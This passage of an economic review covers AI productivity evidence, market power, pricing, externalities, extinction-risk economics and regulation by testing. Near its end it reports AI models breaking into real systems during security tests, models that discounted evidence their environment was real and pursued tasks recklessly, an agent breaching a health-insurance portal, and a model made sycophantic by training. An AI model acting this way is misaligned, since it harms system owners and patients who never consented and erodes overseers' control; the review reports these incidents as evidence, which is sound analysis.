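Imas is more optimistic. He first wrote that gains in individual studies were not yet visible in national statistics, but changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the productivity data. The revised figures showed about 403,000 fewer jobs than statisticians had thought, while output held up, so each worker must have produced more. Erik Brynjolfsson put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and thought the economy had entered the "harvest phase" of the J-curve, as Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity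 liftoff has begun*.

Imas also notes that Furman, previously a sceptic, had come to think that AI might be contributing to higher productivity. Furman's November article is consistent with that, since he still sees a small gain. He and Imas disagree more about how clearly the data show that AI has begun to raise productivity than about whether it has.

The timing of recent productivity growth is a reason for caution about attributing it to AI. According to Furman's figures, as summarised by Imas, productivity grew by 2.2% a year over the six years to the end of 2025 and by 2.5% a year over the last two. This implies growth of about 2% a year from 2020 to 2023, when most firms made little or no use of generative AI. AI could therefore explain only the later acceleration of about half a percentage point, and productivity growth often varies by that much for other reasons.

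Carollo and colleagues similarly find that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, but a boost of about 30% in two uses, according to Lichtenberg's (2026) *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*. The Goldman analysis dates from March and most of the Federal Reserve work from June, so they can't show the effects of newer agents since then.

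### How to tell "late" from "limited"

Economists can use the J-curve to explain away almost any disappointing productivity figures, since firms may still be reorganising if productivity is flat and reorganising faster if it falls. To test the idea, they need to say in advance what evidence would count against it.

The breadth of productivity gains can help distinguish late gains from limited ones. In the 1920s, productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries, and the exception had grown unusually fast in the previous decade. David and Wright compare this to yeast, which makes the whole loaf rise, rather than mushrooms, which come up in scattered places. If AI's gains are late, they should spread from software to other industries as those industries use AI more, but if they are limited, productivity elsewhere should stay flat even after years of heavy use.

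In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) suggest watching for a widening productivity gap between industries where AI could do much of the work, such as information, finance and professional services, and industries where it could do little. In July 2026 they reported that productivity seemed to be growing faster in the more exposed industries, but that the trends had been fairly steady over time. A wider gap would suggest that AI is having an effect, but it wouldn't show whether wider use is still to come or AI is limited to a few industries, since a boom in software alone could also widen the gap. Leaving software out would make the comparison more useful, because it would show whether the gap was also widening for banks, insurers and law firms.

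There are already faint signs that AI is useful across a range of industries. Responses to a survey of nearly 750 finance chiefs, summarised by Imas, imply that AI raised revenue per worker in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services, and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The executives expected these gains to roughly double in 2026. But they also believed that AI had raised productivity considerably more than their revenue figures implied, so their forecasts should be checked against later sales.

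Evidence on reorganisation would also help. The J-curve explains missing gains only if firms are spending heavily on training and new procedures, because that spending lowers measured productivity. If few firms have started, the gains may still come later, but the J-curve can't explain why they are missing now. If many firms had redesigned their work several years ago and were no more productive than similar firms that had not, that would be strong evidence for "limited".

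A deadline is also necessary, since factories took about three decades to benefit fully from electricity. Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon, an economist who is more doubtful about new technology, have a $400 bet on how fast productivity will grow this decade, according to Marketplace (2025). But their bet counts growth from every cause, and the decade was well under way before generative AI became common at work, so Brynjolfsson could win even if AI contributed little. A much better test would be a bet that looks outside software and compares productivity at firms that reorganised around AI with productivity at similar firms that didn't.

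## Are AI models infrastructure, and do their makers have market power?

People who compare AI with electricity often call AI infrastructure. Some mean that AI models need physical infrastructure, such as data centres and chips, just as electricity needed power stations and cables to reach factories. Others mean that a model is itself infrastructure, because its value comes mostly from the many activities it makes possible.

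A product can rely on infrastructure without being infrastructure, and the reverse is also possible. A film-streaming service needs data centres, but its subscribers mostly just watch films. A model small enough to run on a laptop needs no data centre, yet thousands of firms could build products on it. Since almost every online product relies on data centres, only the claim that the models themselves are infrastructure sets AI apart from ordinary goods.

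### Do models fit the definition?

*An Economic Theory* (Frischmann, 2005) defines infrastructure by how people use it. A resource qualifies if people can share it without using it up, if demand for it comes mainly from later productive activities that require it as an input, and if those activities yield a wide range of goods and services. Roads and power grids meet these conditions, and in Frischmann's view lakes, ideas and the internet do too.

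A model file is easy to share, but each answer occupies a chip. Frischmann's category of "partially (non)rival" goods allows for this. On a motorway, for example, an extra car slows other drivers at rush hour but not when the road is empty. Benkler, reviewing Frischmann's later book, objects that such goods are rival, though plentiful over much of their range. Benkler's description fits AI answers better, since each one uses some computing power even when the supplier has idle chips.

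The owner of a congested resource can add capacity, keep some users out at busy times or make everyone wait. Frischmann imagines banning big lorries from a motorway at rush hour to keep it clear for other traffic. AI companies build data centres and also limit use. The AI Downside's *'Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments'* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI brought back a five-hour cap on some ChatGPT Plus features, having removed it earlier in the summer. A shortage of chips could explain this, but so could a wish to move heavy users to more expensive plans.

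Open-weight models are less prone to congestion because any company with enough chips can run them. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found more than 20 suppliers offering some of the same open models, so a queue at one supplier need not delay customers of the others.

Business customers fit Frischmann's criterion about demand, since they buy AI to produce something else. Consumers are harder to classify. Most ChatGPT messages are unrelated to paid work, but Frischmann also counts unpaid production, such as filling in a tax form or planning a child's revision. Someone who role-plays with a chatbot is closer to his example of someone driving for pleasure. He draws no sharp line between production and consumption, and accepts that the internet serves both.

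It is less clear that firms "require" AI models. Most firms that use AI could still go back to working without it, whereas few could give up electricity. A firm that does need a frontier model seldom needs a particular one, so frontier models as a group are closer to being infrastructure than GPT or Claude is alone.

The range of uses is easily wide enough. People use models to produce private goods, such as software for sale. They also use them to produce public goods, which anyone can benefit from once they exist, such as a published proof, and nonmarket goods, which nobody buys or sells, such as a parent's help with homework. Frischmann calls a resource that serves all of these "mixed" infrastructure.

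The mix of goods that users produce with AI models matters for policy. If users make private goods, what they will pay for a model is a fair guide to its value, and the main danger is a supplier that overcharges or shuts out rivals. If they make public or nonmarket goods, they will pay less than the model is worth to society. Surveys and chat logs sort AI use by task, not by who benefits, so they can't show how much of it falls into each group.

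### Why willingness to pay understates the value

Suppose a month of heavy use of an AI model costs $60 to supply, and the company charges $60. A medical researcher expects it to be worth $50 to her career, so she doesn't buy it. If she had, she would have published a free method worth $1,000 to hospitals. The sale would have produced $1,050 of value from $60 of resources, but the demand curve includes only her $50.

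Asking buyers more carefully would not solve this problem, because the researcher may not know what hospitals will do with her method, and the company selling her the tokens knows even less.

When computing capacity is scarce, it may not go to the customers who would create the most value with it, even if all of them make private goods. Suppose a supplier has room for one more customer. An advertising firm would make $90 from the service and its clients would gain a further $10. A translation company would make $60 and its readers would gain $100. The advertising firm can offer more for the capacity, although the translation company would create $160 of total value, compared with the advertising firm's $100. Frischmann raises this possibility in a footnote but leaves it for later work.

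He also concedes that evidence for his broader claim, that infrastructure produces large gains of this sort, is hard to collect. Some later activities do harm, as when a fraudster uses a model to write convincing emails, so willingness to pay can overstate the value of particular uses.

Zhang and Zhang call AI models quasi-public goods and try to measure how public each one is. In their formal model, a company decides how tightly to restrict access by weighing immediate profit against the users, technology and reputation it would gain from openness. They conclude that companies restrict access more than would be best for society. This follows from the model's assumption that openness has benefits for outsiders that the company cannot charge for. The model doesn't show how large those benefits are.

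Their Public Goods Index is meant to supply the numbers. It averages three scores between 0 and 1:

| Model | Non-rivalry | Ease of access | Net benefit to others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.767 |
| Qwen | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.633 |
| Claude | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.537 |
| Gemini | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.520 |
| ChatGPT | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.383 |

The non-rivalry scores are hard to accept. Anyone can download Qwen, Alibaba's open model, and run it without limiting anyone else's use, yet it scores 0.30 while Claude, which people can use only within Anthropic's limits, scores 0.98. Zhang and Zhang attribute Llama's first place to its exceptional benefit to others, but their table gives Qwen the higher score for that. Llama ranks first because of its non-rivalry score, and without that column Qwen would lead by 0.80 to 0.65. The benefit scores are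 based on proxies such as downloads and academic citations. The description of models as shareable but excludable is sound, but the index adds little to it.

### The natural monopoly argument

Railways and power grids are also standard examples of natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. If C is the cost of producing a given quantity, then splitting that quantity between two firms costs more:

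C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has this structure. They point to the high fixed cost of training, which is spread over more answers as use grows, so the average cost of an answer falls. A company with a popular model also collects more data from users. If it can use that data to improve the model, it attracts still more users, and a small early lead could become impossible to overtake.

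Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that the size of the fixed cost matters only relative to demand. They cite estimates that training GPT-5 cost about $1 billion and answering ChatGPT users' requests perhaps $5 billion, while OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 was more than $13 billion. On these figures, splitting the market between two companies would raise the total cost from $6 billion to $7 billion, a modest price for having a competitor.

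Anthropic's accounts suggest a much higher cost, since in the first half of 2026 it spent about four times as much on computing for research as on serving customers. If two such companies split the same customers and each paid for their own research, together they would spend 80% more than one company would. Some of the extra spending would be useful, because two research programmes make different discoveries. But a company must keep paying for research to stay at the frontier, so competing there costs far more than training one model.

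Goldstein and Salib also point out that once a factory reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next one as cheaply as the first firm could. This applies to data centres but not to models, because the established company only has to copy its existing model onto new chips, whereas a newcomer has to train its own.

They are more persuasive about companies that follow close behind the leaders. If training costs keep halving every eight months, matching a $100 million model two years later would cost about $12.5 million. Performance also improves slowly as computing power rises. If, for illustration, a model's errors fell in proportion to computing power raised to the power of 0.05, a rival with a tenth of the computing power would make only about 12% more errors.

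Goldstein and Salib's main example is V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek said in late 2024 it had trained for just over $5 million. V3 clearly outperformed GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. Kannegieter (2025), in *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously*, notes that DeepSeek's figure covers only part of the cost, and that analysts put the company's spending on hardware alone at many hundreds of millions of dollars. Goldstein and Salib accept that the figure leaves out research, but argue that others can now repeat the work cheaply because the research has been done.

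User data may also matter less than it once did. Companies now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones. This depends more on well-designed problems than on having many users. Goldstein and Salib add that too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse, as OpenAI found when one of its models became sycophantic. They acknowledge that user data could become important again for jobs that are hard to simulate, such as an electrician's.

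### What the market looks like

The market for AI models does not look like a monopoly. Demirer and Fradkin's team studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models through one connection. During 2025, the number of models available there grew from 253 to 651, and the number of companies making them grew from 43 to 85. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point. But most of the new companies made open models, and the number of companies making closed ones hardly changed.

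OpenRouter's customers probably switch more readily than most. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that the site has just under 1% of the market for running models. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, about half of firms used only one model in a typical month of mid-2025, and most of the others gave a single model over 90% of their business. This doesn't prove that customers are locked in, because a firm that stays with one supplier may still be free to leave.

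Goldstein and Salib offer falling prices as evidence of competition. In 2025, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model and then $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. But competition has not driven the price of the best models steadily down. GPT-6 Astra, near the top of OpenAI's 2026 range, again costs $10, though customers may well be better off because they get a far better model.

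Open models put more pressure on prices at the lower end of the market. Demirer and colleagues found that they were about 90% cheaper than closed models of similar measured ability, yet accounted for less than 30% of the tokens used. Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon released in December 2026, shows why a large discount may not be enough to attract users. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, from The Rundown AI, reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

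Suppose Opus costs $1 a task and Ergo 10 cents. If each failure costs the customer $10 of a programmer's time, the average task costs $2.50 with Opus and $3.60 with Ergo. If a failure costs only $2, the averages are $1.30 and 80 cents. Ergo is cheaper overall whenever a failure costs less than $4.50. Leading companies can therefore charge high prices only for work where mistakes are expensive.

This fits the conclusion of *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, that makers of closed models keep their pricing power in high-value work. The study's main statistic is less convincing. Across models, a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, but more expensive models are usually better, which hides much of customers' response to price. When Demirer and colleagues compared suppliers of the same model from day to day, a 10% price cut was associated with slightly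 more than 10% more use.

Distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) helps followers catch up, but how much it helps is disputed. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quotes an American official who says Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the developers call it one factor among several. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competitors. If the official is right and such bans become enforceable, the leaders could keep their advantage for longer.

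Goldstein and Salib argue that no single company can take the whole market if some people prefer Claude's manner and others ChatGPT's. But such preferences also give each seller some market power. When Anthropic released new Sonnet models, they took business mainly from older Sonnets.

Kannegieter considers the opposite possibility, that models become commodities, as interchangeable as corn or crude oil. Profits would then move to the applications built on models or to the chips and cloud services they run on. Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which competition leaves AI companies with margins of 1%. The main scenarios Peterson uses to justify the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic require cash margins of 25% or 40%, so investors appear to expect these companies to have considerable and lasting market power.

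So far, a few companies have temporary market power in AI for the most demanding work and much less in AI for work that last year's models can do, so the evidence supports neither future.

### Who pays when an AI company has market power?

A seller's margin on a consumer good is paid mainly by its customers, but the margin on an intermediate good also affects others in the economy. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model these effects for a country that buys its AI from a single foreign company. The company charges a usage fee for each unit of AI and an access fee that each firm must pay to use any AI.

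The usage fee raises the cost of everything that firms make with AI:

price = markup × (wages per unit + AI usage fee per unit)

If firms pay $3 in wages and a $1 fee for each unit, and set the price a third above cost, the price is $5.33. If the fee rises by $1 to $2, the price rises by $1.33 to $6.67.

The access fee reduces the number of firms that can survive, because in the model that number is proportional to customers' spending divided by each firm's fixed costs. If those costs are $100,000 and the AI company adds an access fee of $25,000, the number of firms falls by a fifth even if spending stays the same. Customers then have less choice, which is a separate loss in the model.

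Athey and Scott Morton describe a "double harm" to workers, who can face both lower wages and higher prices. Firms that adopt AI stop employing some workers, who crowd into other industries and push down wages there. In standard trade theory, a rise in the price of the new technology would at least bring back some of the lost jobs. Athey and Scott Morton assume that firms adopt AI either completely or not at all, so a slightly higher fee brings back no jobs and only makes goods more expensive.

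When a country imports AI, a monopolist's profits go abroad. Suppose workers in the country earn $100 for a task that AI can do for $10, and earn $70 elsewhere once AI replaces them. If competition keeps the price of AI at $10, customers save $90, workers lose $30 and the country gains $60. A monopolist could charge up to $70, because above that price firms would rehire the workers, who would now accept $70. At $70, customers save $30, workers lose $30 and the country gains nothing, while the foreign company makes $60.

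Any further damage leaves the country worse off than before AI arrived. That damage could come from an access fee that drives out firms, or from a fall in the world price of services the country exports, such as call-centre work. No single firm has a reason to prevent this, because none takes account of lower wages elsewhere or money leaving the country. The same reasoning can apply within the AI company's own country if the company's profits go to a small group of owners.

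Athey and Scott Morton describe their model as stylised and present it as a research agenda. It contains no estimate of what any country has lost. It also assumes a single seller, which is far from the present market, where they accept that open AI models and fast followers might hold prices down. But the same harm could come from a monopoly in chips or cloud computing, even if dozens of companies made AI models.

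Their most practical result is that capping one fee does little good, because the seller can raise the other. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin reach a related conclusion in *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*. In their theory, a company does best by having customers commit to spending a certain amount, then charging them for tokens at marginal cost. A regulator who looked only at token prices would see no margin.

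### What an investment bust would leave behind

Investors in railways, electricity and telecoms lost fortunes, but the tracks, power stations and cables remained for others to use. In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Kshirsagar doubts that AI would leave such a legacy. Track laid in the 1880s was still useful in the 1920s, and much of the fibre-optic cable from the 1990s is in use today, but he puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years. A newcomer who bought a bankrupt company's two-year-old chips would have to compete against companies with current ones.

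That is a good reason to doubt that cheap second-hand chips would lead to new frontier companies. The chips could still run smaller models for customers who don't need the best. Data-centre buildings and their power connections should also outlast the chips inside them.

Kshirsagar thinks open-weight models might be the most useful thing left behind. A model file doesn't wear out, although its knowledge becomes outdated and somebody must still pay for chips to run it. The procedures and training that firms have built around AI would also survive if firms could transfer them to an open model.

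He also argues that AI companies can keep gains that railways and utilities had to leave to their customers. A railway charged by weight and distance, could not tell which farms were most profitable, and faced high barriers to entering farming. An AI supplier can see which of its customers' products are growing and launch competing ones, as Microsoft and Google are well placed to do with office software. This worry is reasonable, and it points to a value of usage data that Goldstein and Salib overlook in their argument about training.

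His point about pricing is weaker. Like a charge per kilowatt-hour, a charge per token rises with use and takes no direct share of the customer's profit. The important difference is that regulators cap what utilities charge but not what AI suppliers charge, so an AI supplier without close rivals could raise its price. The alliances between cloud and AI companies also look looser than he suggests, since Anthropic sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

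### What each remedy assumes

Narechania and Sitaraman propose regulating AI companies as utilities. This makes sense if one company can serve the market much more cheaply than several, and if followers can't catch up before it exploits its position. Regulators must also be able to say what a good service is and what it should cost. They can do this for tap water, which hardly changes from year to year. Goldstein and Salib argue that doing it for AI would be disastrous, because even experts can't predict which research will succeed and the best way to find out is to let many companies try. Athey and Scott Morton's result implies that regulators would also have to control access fees, not just token prices.

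The case for public provision assumes instead that AI has valuable uses that nobody will pay enough for. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a state-run company would succeed, because private investors already spend enormous sums and skilled researchers are scarce. That is a strong objection to building a public rival to GPT, but it doesn't answer Frischmann's concern, since more private investment won't make the medical researcher's project profitable. A government could pay for her tokens, or for chips that universities use to run open models. It would still have to choose which projects to support without knowing what they will be worth.

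Ordinary competition law requires the fewest assumptions. It assumes that rivals can survive if the leading companies don't buy them, exclude them or fix prices with them, and that authorities can detect such conduct in time. The first assumption fits the current market fairly well.

But the law's usual test could miss some of the harm. Chapman explains in *Antitrust in the Age of AI* that American enforcement has long followed the consumer welfare standard, which tolerates a dominant company if its position comes from efficiency and doesn't lead to higher prices, lower quality or less output. The displaced workers in Athey and Scott Morton's model are harmed partly through lower wages, which this standard would not count. A standard that protects competition itself would also cover people as workers and suppliers, though Chapman notes that supporters of the existing test worry that pursuing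 broader aims could hurt consumers.

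## Which costs and benefits does the price of AI leave out?

Even if competition pushed the price of AI down to the cost of supplying it, that price would cover only the costs that AI companies pay themselves. To judge whether a sale is good for society as a whole, economists add what happens to everyone else:

social value = private value − external cost + external benefit

Private value is what the buyer and seller gain between them. In the earlier example of a month's AI service that costs $12 to supply, a sale to the subscriber who values it at $30 is worthwhile even if it does $5 of harm to other people. But if another subscriber values the month at only $15, the private gain is $3, and the same $5 of harm leaves society $2 worse off. The price doesn't prevent that sale because it leaves out the harm.

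The usual remedy is a corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou. It is set at the harm that one more sale does to outsiders, less any benefit to them:

corrective tax = external cost − external benefit

With a $5 tax, the company needs at least $17 to cover its costs, so the first subscriber still buys but the second does not. If outsiders gain more than they lose, the tax becomes a subsidy. The government doesn't have to judge who should use AI or for what, but it does need to know the net loss to outsiders, which is $5 here.

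### The price of a rare disaster

For the largest harms that AI might do, nobody knows that number. Suppose there is a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that AI causes $1 trillion of damage, and 100 million people use it:

$1 trillion × 1/10,000 ÷ 100 million users = $1 per user per year

Few subscribers paying $20 a month would notice an extra dollar a year. If the chance is 1 in 100, the same calculation gives $100 a year, or 42% of the $240 they pay.

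Experience is a poor way to find out which figure is right. Ten years without a disaster would be 99.9% likely at the lower risk and 90% likely at the higher one, so such a decade would be only weak evidence for the lower figure. It would take about 300 years without a disaster to rule out a 1-in-100 annual risk at the usual 5% significance level. AI will also change in the meantime, so a good record with old models may not apply to new ones.

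A regulator could average the two figures, weighted by probability, but the higher one would account for most of the average. A regulator who gives the lower risk a 90% chance and the higher one a 10% chance should charge $10.90 a year, $10 of which comes from the higher risk.

Charging every user the same amount may also fail to reduce the danger. If the risk comes from a company's decision to release a powerful model without enough safeguards, a $100 tax on each user raises $10 billion a year but gives the company little reason to add safeguards, because its users would pay the same tax on a safer model.

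Making the company pay for damage after it happens would reward safeguards without requiring anyone to agree on its probability first. But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a firm with $100 billion in assets can choose a riskier product that earns an extra $4 billion a year but has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, so society loses $6 billion a year on average. The firm can lose at most $100 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion a year, so it gains $3 billion a year on average. If the disaster happens, the firm goes bankrupt and its victims bear the other $900 billion.

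### Testing, taxes and permission

AI companies may also consider their products safer than other people do. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) works out what a regulator should do in that case. In its model, a developer can first release an AI system to everyone or only to a group of testers, whose experience may reveal how harmful it is. The developer later decides whether to sell it to the whole population or withdraw it.

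Each user's activity harms everyone a little, as when AI makes it easier to spread falsehoods. The developer suffers this harm like anybody else but ignores what it does to the other N households. The two tests for release are therefore very different:

developer releases if: value to a user ≥ harm to one person

society gains if: value to a user ≥ (N + 1) × harm to one person

If an AI system is worth $50 to each user in a town of 1,000 households, and every extra user costs each person 10 cents, a developer that counts only its own 10 cents will release the system. Society should compare the $50 with the full cost of each extra user, which is $100.10 once the households' $100 is included.

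A tax on the actual damage would solve this if everyone agreed about the risk, because the developer would expect to pay $100 per user and would hold the product back. But a developer who believes the harm is only 2 cents per person expects a tax of $20 and releases the product. If society is right, the developer will owe much more than it expected, but only after the damage is done.

The regulator could instead charge in advance for the damage it expects. That can produce the right decision about full release, but it still leads to too much testing, because an optimistic developer expects the test to go well and so sees more to gain from adding testers. If the chance of learning something useful rises with the square root of the number of testers, a developer who sees three times as much benefit per unit of cost wants nine times as many testers, say 3,600 instead of 400.

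In principle, a regulator could correct for this by taxing optimistic developers more, but it can't observe what developers believe, and every developer would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour a rule that works whatever the developer believes. The regulator allows immediate release if uncertainty about harm is low. Otherwise, it limits how many people can test the product and uses the results to decide whether to approve it or order its withdrawal. In the model, this rule gives the best possible outcome even if the developer could go bankrupt, because it does not depend on the developer expecting to pay for any harm.

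Permission's advantage over taxes depends partly on how a tax is defined. Guerreiro and colleagues compare permission with a tax at a constant rate per user. They note that a tax that confiscated all the revenue of anyone who broke the testing limit would work just as well. Such a tax amounts to a limit with a financial penalty.

The result also depends on whether people disagree about risk. In an earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) assumed that everyone had the same beliefs and let the developer choose how novel to make its system. With approval alone, developers still built systems that were too risky. Compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome if testing was cheap.

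AI companies may not always be the optimists. The 2025 version quotes an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he still expected serious or potentially serious problems in cybersecurity and biology. But he thought the only way to address such risks was "to ship product and learn". That view fits the prediction that developers will want more exposure than society does.

A more serious weakness is that Guerreiro and colleagues' model makes testing and withdrawal look easy. Ten thousand testers might show that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but they are very unlikely to set off a disaster that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening in a year. The paper also counts red teaming as testing. Red teams are experts paid to look for weaknesses, and they have a better chance of finding rare dangers. Withdrawal works for an AI model that runs only on its owner's computers,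 but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. The analysis also takes society's beliefs as the standard, so a regulator who is too pessimistic would block useful products.

Some costs missing from the price fall on buyers. Suppose a chatbot is worth $50 to a user but manipulates them into wasting $15. A user who knew this would pay at most $35, while one who didn't would pay up to $50. Guerreiro and colleagues call such harms "internalities" and find that they widen the gap between what developers do and what would be best for society. They also make what people will pay a less reliable measure of what a product is worth to them.

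### Should AI spread more slowly?

Testing is one way to learn about a danger, and waiting is another. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy where each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster happens, some industries won't be able to switch back. An industry should adopt the technology when:

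extra output now > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × lasting loss if stuck

The estimated chance of disaster falls with each year that passes safely. In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance at the start that a disaster will ever occur, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the industries using the technology would then be stuck with it, and the damage would be between one and five times what each of them produces. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Putting these numbers into their formula gives the following results for a new technology that improves by 2.6% or 3.8% a year:

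| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still to come | Best adoption at 2.6% | Best adoption at 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

After the first few decades, the better technology should spread more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster improvement increases the possible damage. Faster improvement also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay sacrifices relatively little.

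Americans have taken up AI much faster than this, with about 45% of workers using generative AI for their jobs in May 2026. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because adoption in the model means that a whole industry has changed how it produces things and might be unable to change back. An employee who uses a chatbot for a few hours a week has not made that kind of change.

The case for delay depends on the assumption that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many industries use the technology. Gans (2024) argues that if people learn about AI's harms by using it, faster adoption may be better, as long as they can reverse it. Which argument applies probably depends on the harm. A bank can try an AI system in one branch and switch it off, but Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even if chatbots clearly harmed learning.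 They also accept that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse, and warn that nobody knows the right values for their formula.

Acemoglu and Lensman's analysis supports treating industries differently. A single tax on AI would delay adoption in every industry, but the industries with the least to lose would still adopt it first, even if they did the most harm to others. They give the example of disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Keeping AI out of the most dangerous uses until the risk is clearer can correct the order of adoption, and combining such a ban with a general tax works even better.

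### Growth against survival

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. Suppose advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Judging by what Americans give up to reduce their risk of death, Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. Society should then keep using AI as long as:

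yearly risk × value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption ≤ yearly growth

At first, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so a 1% risk of death is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, and the 10% growth is worth the risk. As people get richer, more consumption adds less to their well-being and they have more to lose by dying. They should stop taking the risk when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 1% risk then cancels out the 10% growth.

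When that happens depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. If every doubling adds the same amount to well-being, society should continue for 40 years, by which time consumption would be 55 times higher and the total risk of extinction would be one in three. Economists more often assume that the benefits fade faster. Under one such assumption, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the left side starts at 12% and nobody should use the technology at all. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", so his model can show how sensitive the answer is but not whether to go ahead.

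Longer lives would change the calculation more than greater wealth would. In a second version of the model, the risk comes all at once and the benefit of extra consumption again falls quickly. Society should then accept a risk of up to about 5% for 10% growth, and only 7% for unlimited consumption. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise to 29%, because people would be accepting one risk of death to reduce another.

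Jones leaves out the possibility of making AI safer first. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider extinction much worse, so they should accept less risk than his figures suggest.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates how much spending on AI safety is justified. At usual valuations of life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. If AI poses that risk over the next two decades, it could be worth spending 5% of GDP each year to prevent it, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP is justified even without counting future generations. An ordinary market won't raise that money, because one customer who cancels a subscription barely changes the danger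 for anyone, including themselves.

### Attacks and break-ins

None of these models uses data on harm that AI has already done. The best evidence so far concerns cyberattacks. In November 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. The consequences ranged from outages to attackers gaining control of systems.

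*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's finding that AI tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, although they gave typical attackers no new abilities and none of the weaknesses exploited was new. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a health-care organisation in which an agent with very basic instructions found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

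AI can do a lot of damage by making existing attacks cheaper, even if it gives criminals no new abilities. Suppose an attack takes $1,000 of a criminal's time and brings in $300 on average, so nobody attempts it. If AI cuts the cost to $50, the criminal makes an average profit of $250, while the victim may lose $5,000 and the company that sold the AI might receive a few dollars.

AI companies often receive nothing from attackers, because many attackers use cheap open models or buy stolen access from illegal resellers. A tax on the tokens that OpenAI or Anthropic sells would not reach users of open models and would make the alternatives to those tokens more attractive.

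The size of the harm is unknown. The agency's warning, as Johnson and Martin report it, does not give the number of attacks or estimate the losses. The agency also says that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen, so some of the harm comes from victims' own neglect. But patients have no say in how well a hospital protects their records.

AI companies have also caused break-ins with no criminal involved. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed login details. Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which testers had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The company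 concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

The owners of those systems had not bought anything from Anthropic or agreed to take part in a test. Testing for harm can therefore itself cause harm, which is why Guerreiro and colleagues limit the number of testers.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health-insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government was not told until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay matters for any system that makes companies pay for damage, because people can't claim for harm they don't know about. Both cases show that outsiders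 can bear costs, but neither comes with an estimate of total losses that could be used to set a tax.

### Electricity

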